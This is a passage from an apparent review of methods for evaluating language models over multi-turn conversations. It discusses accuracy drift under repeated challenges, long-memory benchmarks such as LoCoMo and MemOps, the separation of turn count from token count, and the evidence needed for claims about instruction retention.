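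Predictions beyond ten answers are less reliable. With "Are you sure?", the equation predicts that Gemini's accuracy will eventually fall from 41.4% to 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy measured over ten answers was 36.4%. The slip rate also depends on what the user says. When He and colleagues repeated the question without challenging the answer, accuracy changed by less than three points. "Recovery" in these tests also includes lucky guesses. On a very hard exam, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose from about 10% to about 12% under repeated challenges, possibly because it kept switching between wrong answers and sometimes chose the right one.

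In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how errors persist across a series of separate questions. On one set of trivia questions, three open models gave a wrong answer 44% of the time after a wrong one and 32% of the time after a right one. The gap suggests that errors carry over a little, but it may instead reflect clusters of hard questions, because the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other. Shuffling the questions weakened the effect, which fits either explanation.

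The equation predicts that accuracy will level off when a chatbot can recover from errors. *Drift No More?* found that drift settled at a stable level, and in Munnangi and Savage's medical threads, GPT-5 scored 59.0 on the third question and 61.4 and 60.4 on later groups of questions. However, a chatbot that always failed in 9% of conversations and made no errors in the rest would also settle at 91%, without ever recovering. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to follow individual conversations rather than averages.

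### Tests with very long histories

Much longer tests might catch what short ones miss. The two best known are LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which both consist of questions about long chat histories. According to *AMA* (2026), LoCoMo has ten conversations of about 16,600 tokens each, spread over 27 sessions on average, and the standard version of LongMemEval pairs each question with a history of about 115,000 tokens.

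Memory systems, which store a history and pick out the relevant parts for a model to read, now do very well on both LongMemEval and LoCoMo. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% on LongMemEval and 90.91% on LoCoMo, and *EnSIMem* (2026) reports 92.8% and about 90%. LoCoMo scores may have little room left to improve. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers. It also cites a model judge that accepted 62.81% of deliberately wrong answers.

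These scores are weak evidence of how well a model follows a live conversation. *EnSIMem* reached 90.6% on LoCoMo using GPT-4o-mini, yet that model lost over a third of its score when it received short tasks in pieces. *MemStrata* passes its model only 24,000 tokens, about 22% of a standard LongMemEval history, so much of the task is finding the right passages. The model also never has to take part in the conversation. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) adds that both tests mix memory with reasoning. One LoCoMo question is about a speaker's financial status, but the passage that is supposed to contain the answer never mentions wealth or income.

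Newer tests use longer histories. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduced BEAM, with histories of up to 10 million tokens. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) goes up to about 115 million, but its histories are records of agents using websites, not conversations, so it is less direct evidence of how well models follow a conversation.

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps LoCoMo's conversations and adds remarks that matter later, though the user doesn't mention them again. For example, a user says they are studying for an important exam and want few distractions, then much later asks whether to start a new TV series. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.78 on the original questions and 26.06 on the new ones. The test has no short version, so the low score could mean that the model lost the remark in the long conversation or that it didn't see why the remark mattered.

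For *MemOps*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote short conversations in which users state facts, correct them or ask the assistant to forget them. Models answered the same 2,006 questions twice, once right after a conversation of about 2,600 tokens and once with the parts of that conversation scattered through about 61,000 tokens of other chat.

| Model | Accuracy, short history | Accuracy, long history |
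|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.8% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0% | 79.8% |

Claude's error rate was 8.4% with the short history and 21.0% with the long one, so more than half of its errors on the long version came from the added load. A test with only long histories would not have separated these from the errors Claude makes even with a short history. DeepSeek's slight improvement may be noise, since Hao and colleagues say their model judge was somewhat unstable.

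### Separating turns from tokens

The long histories in *MemOps* contain more messages as well as more tokens, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) has the same problem because it places a yes-or-no question at turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21 of a growing conversation. Researchers can separate the effects by holding either the number of messages or the number of tokens fixed while changing the other.

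*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of turns while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. Two copies of a model played cooperative games in which each had information the other lacked. In one game, a player described a photograph and the other had to find it among six. Each player could use 128 tokens, divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With more turns, scores mostly stayed flat or fell, and on the picture games every model got worse. More turns should never hurt, because the players could always split the same messages into smaller pieces.

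The token limit was only a maximum. In the photograph game, Gemini 2.5 Pro used on average fewer than four of the 16 available turns, so it also exchanged fewer tokens. Its lower score is at least partly due to stopping too early, and it may not have lost track of the conversation.

Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, kept the number of turns the same and varied the content of the earlier ones. When o4-mini got a programming task in one message, 56.8% of its programs were correct and secure. When two unrelated requests came first, the figure was 58%. When the first two requests built up to the final program, it fell to 38.7%, even though those conversations had about half as many tokens. The researchers joined the code from all three replies before testing it, which may have added errors. But the figure also fell to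 48.1% on tasks where the user revised earlier instructions.

The number of turns matters less than whether a reply depends on the earlier ones. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the number of turns and scores when researchers supplied and checked the history. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), success rates were 45.8%, 46.6% and 46.8% for tutoring dialogues of four, six and eight turns. Adding turns makes a test of conversation better only if the new turns give the model something to keep, revise or repair.

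### Matching claims to evidence

Some claims can only be tested over many turns. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave models an instruction such as "Don't use any pronouns" at the start of a 50-turn conversation and graded every reply. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. A steady decline would be about 0.6% per turn, which a two-turn test would almost certainly miss. Accuracy returned to its starting level whenever a new instruction replaced the old one, so harder tasks late in the conversation can't explain the drop.

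Other claims need a comparison with people. In Eisenstein and colleagues' games, humans succeeded about as often as the models but used fewer tokens and had more coherent dialogues. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

The table gives the least evidence that would support four common claims.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | What a two-turn test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Understands a dialogue" | Questions whose answers change when an earlier message changes, on dialogues of the length and kind the claim covers | Links between distant messages |
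| "Keeps an instruction" | Grades for every reply the model writes, over as many turns as the claim covers, with other tasks in between | Slow decline |
| "Recovers from misunderstanding" | Conversations that contain a real mistake, including the model's own, with grades for the reply after the correction and for later ones | Whether the correction lasts |
| "Converses like a person" | Free conversation with varied users, compared with people doing the same tasks, on both results and manner | Most changes of subject, later commitments and repeated repair |

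The first claim may not hold for dialogues of a different length or kind, because scores may not carry over to them. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of long online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.0% and GPT-5 58.3%.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues write that the instruction-retention category of MultiChallenge evaluates whether models follow first-turn instructions "throughout the entire multi-turn conversation". But the model writes only the last reply, after a history that the researchers supply. A failure shows that the model didn't follow the instruction throughout, but a pass shows only that it followed the instruction once, perhaps with the help of earlier replies that it could imitate. If a model had a 90% chance of following an instruction in each reply, independently, it would pass this test 90% of the time but follow the instruction in five replies in a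 row only 59% of the time.

The results support the claim that leading models of 2024 often broke an early instruction in the last reply of conversations chosen to be difficult. The failure rate doesn't show how often models forget instructions in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only conversations in which several models had failed.

### Controls, repeated runs and languages

A low score in conversation is hard to interpret without a score on the same task given in a single message. *The Cost of Conversation* shows why the wording of that message matters. The 18 models tested kept 97.0% of their original score on video questions when the clues came as a list in one message, and 75.2% when they came one per turn. Kimi-VL-A3B kept only 74.2% with the list and 45.8% with separate turns, so nearly half of its loss with separate turns came from the list format rather than the conversation.

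Each model needs its own control, such as its score when the questions are given in full. In Handa and Azad's study, Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on full questions but about the same when the questions came in pieces.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to compare a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request on its own. If the conversation didn't affect quality, the reply given in conversation would win half the time. It won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B. Because the last request always made sense by itself, this test measures whether a surrounding conversation makes replies worse, but not whether a model can use what the user said earlier.

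Repeated runs are needed to show how reliable a model is on any one task. One run of each conversation can give a good estimate of the average, and in *The Cost of Conversation* averages moved by at most 0.9 points on a rerun. Repeated runs are also no substitute for more tasks. If the results of any two runs of a task have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs of each of 40 tasks give about as much information on average accuracy as single runs of 73 tasks.

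Most of this evidence is in English. *SEQUOR* takes its instructions only from English conversations. Multi-IF, an earlier test of instructions over several turns, covers other languages but concentrates on rules that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals. Misunderstandings may depend more on the language than these rules do. Japanese and Korean speakers often leave out the subject or object of a sentence, so a short follow-up can leave more for the model to work out. People also differ in how openly they correct someone, and a model that responds well to "No, I meant six people" may miss a polite hint. Translating an English test would not reveal this, because the simulated user would still make corrections the way the English script does. A claim about users in general needs conversations written by speakers of each language.
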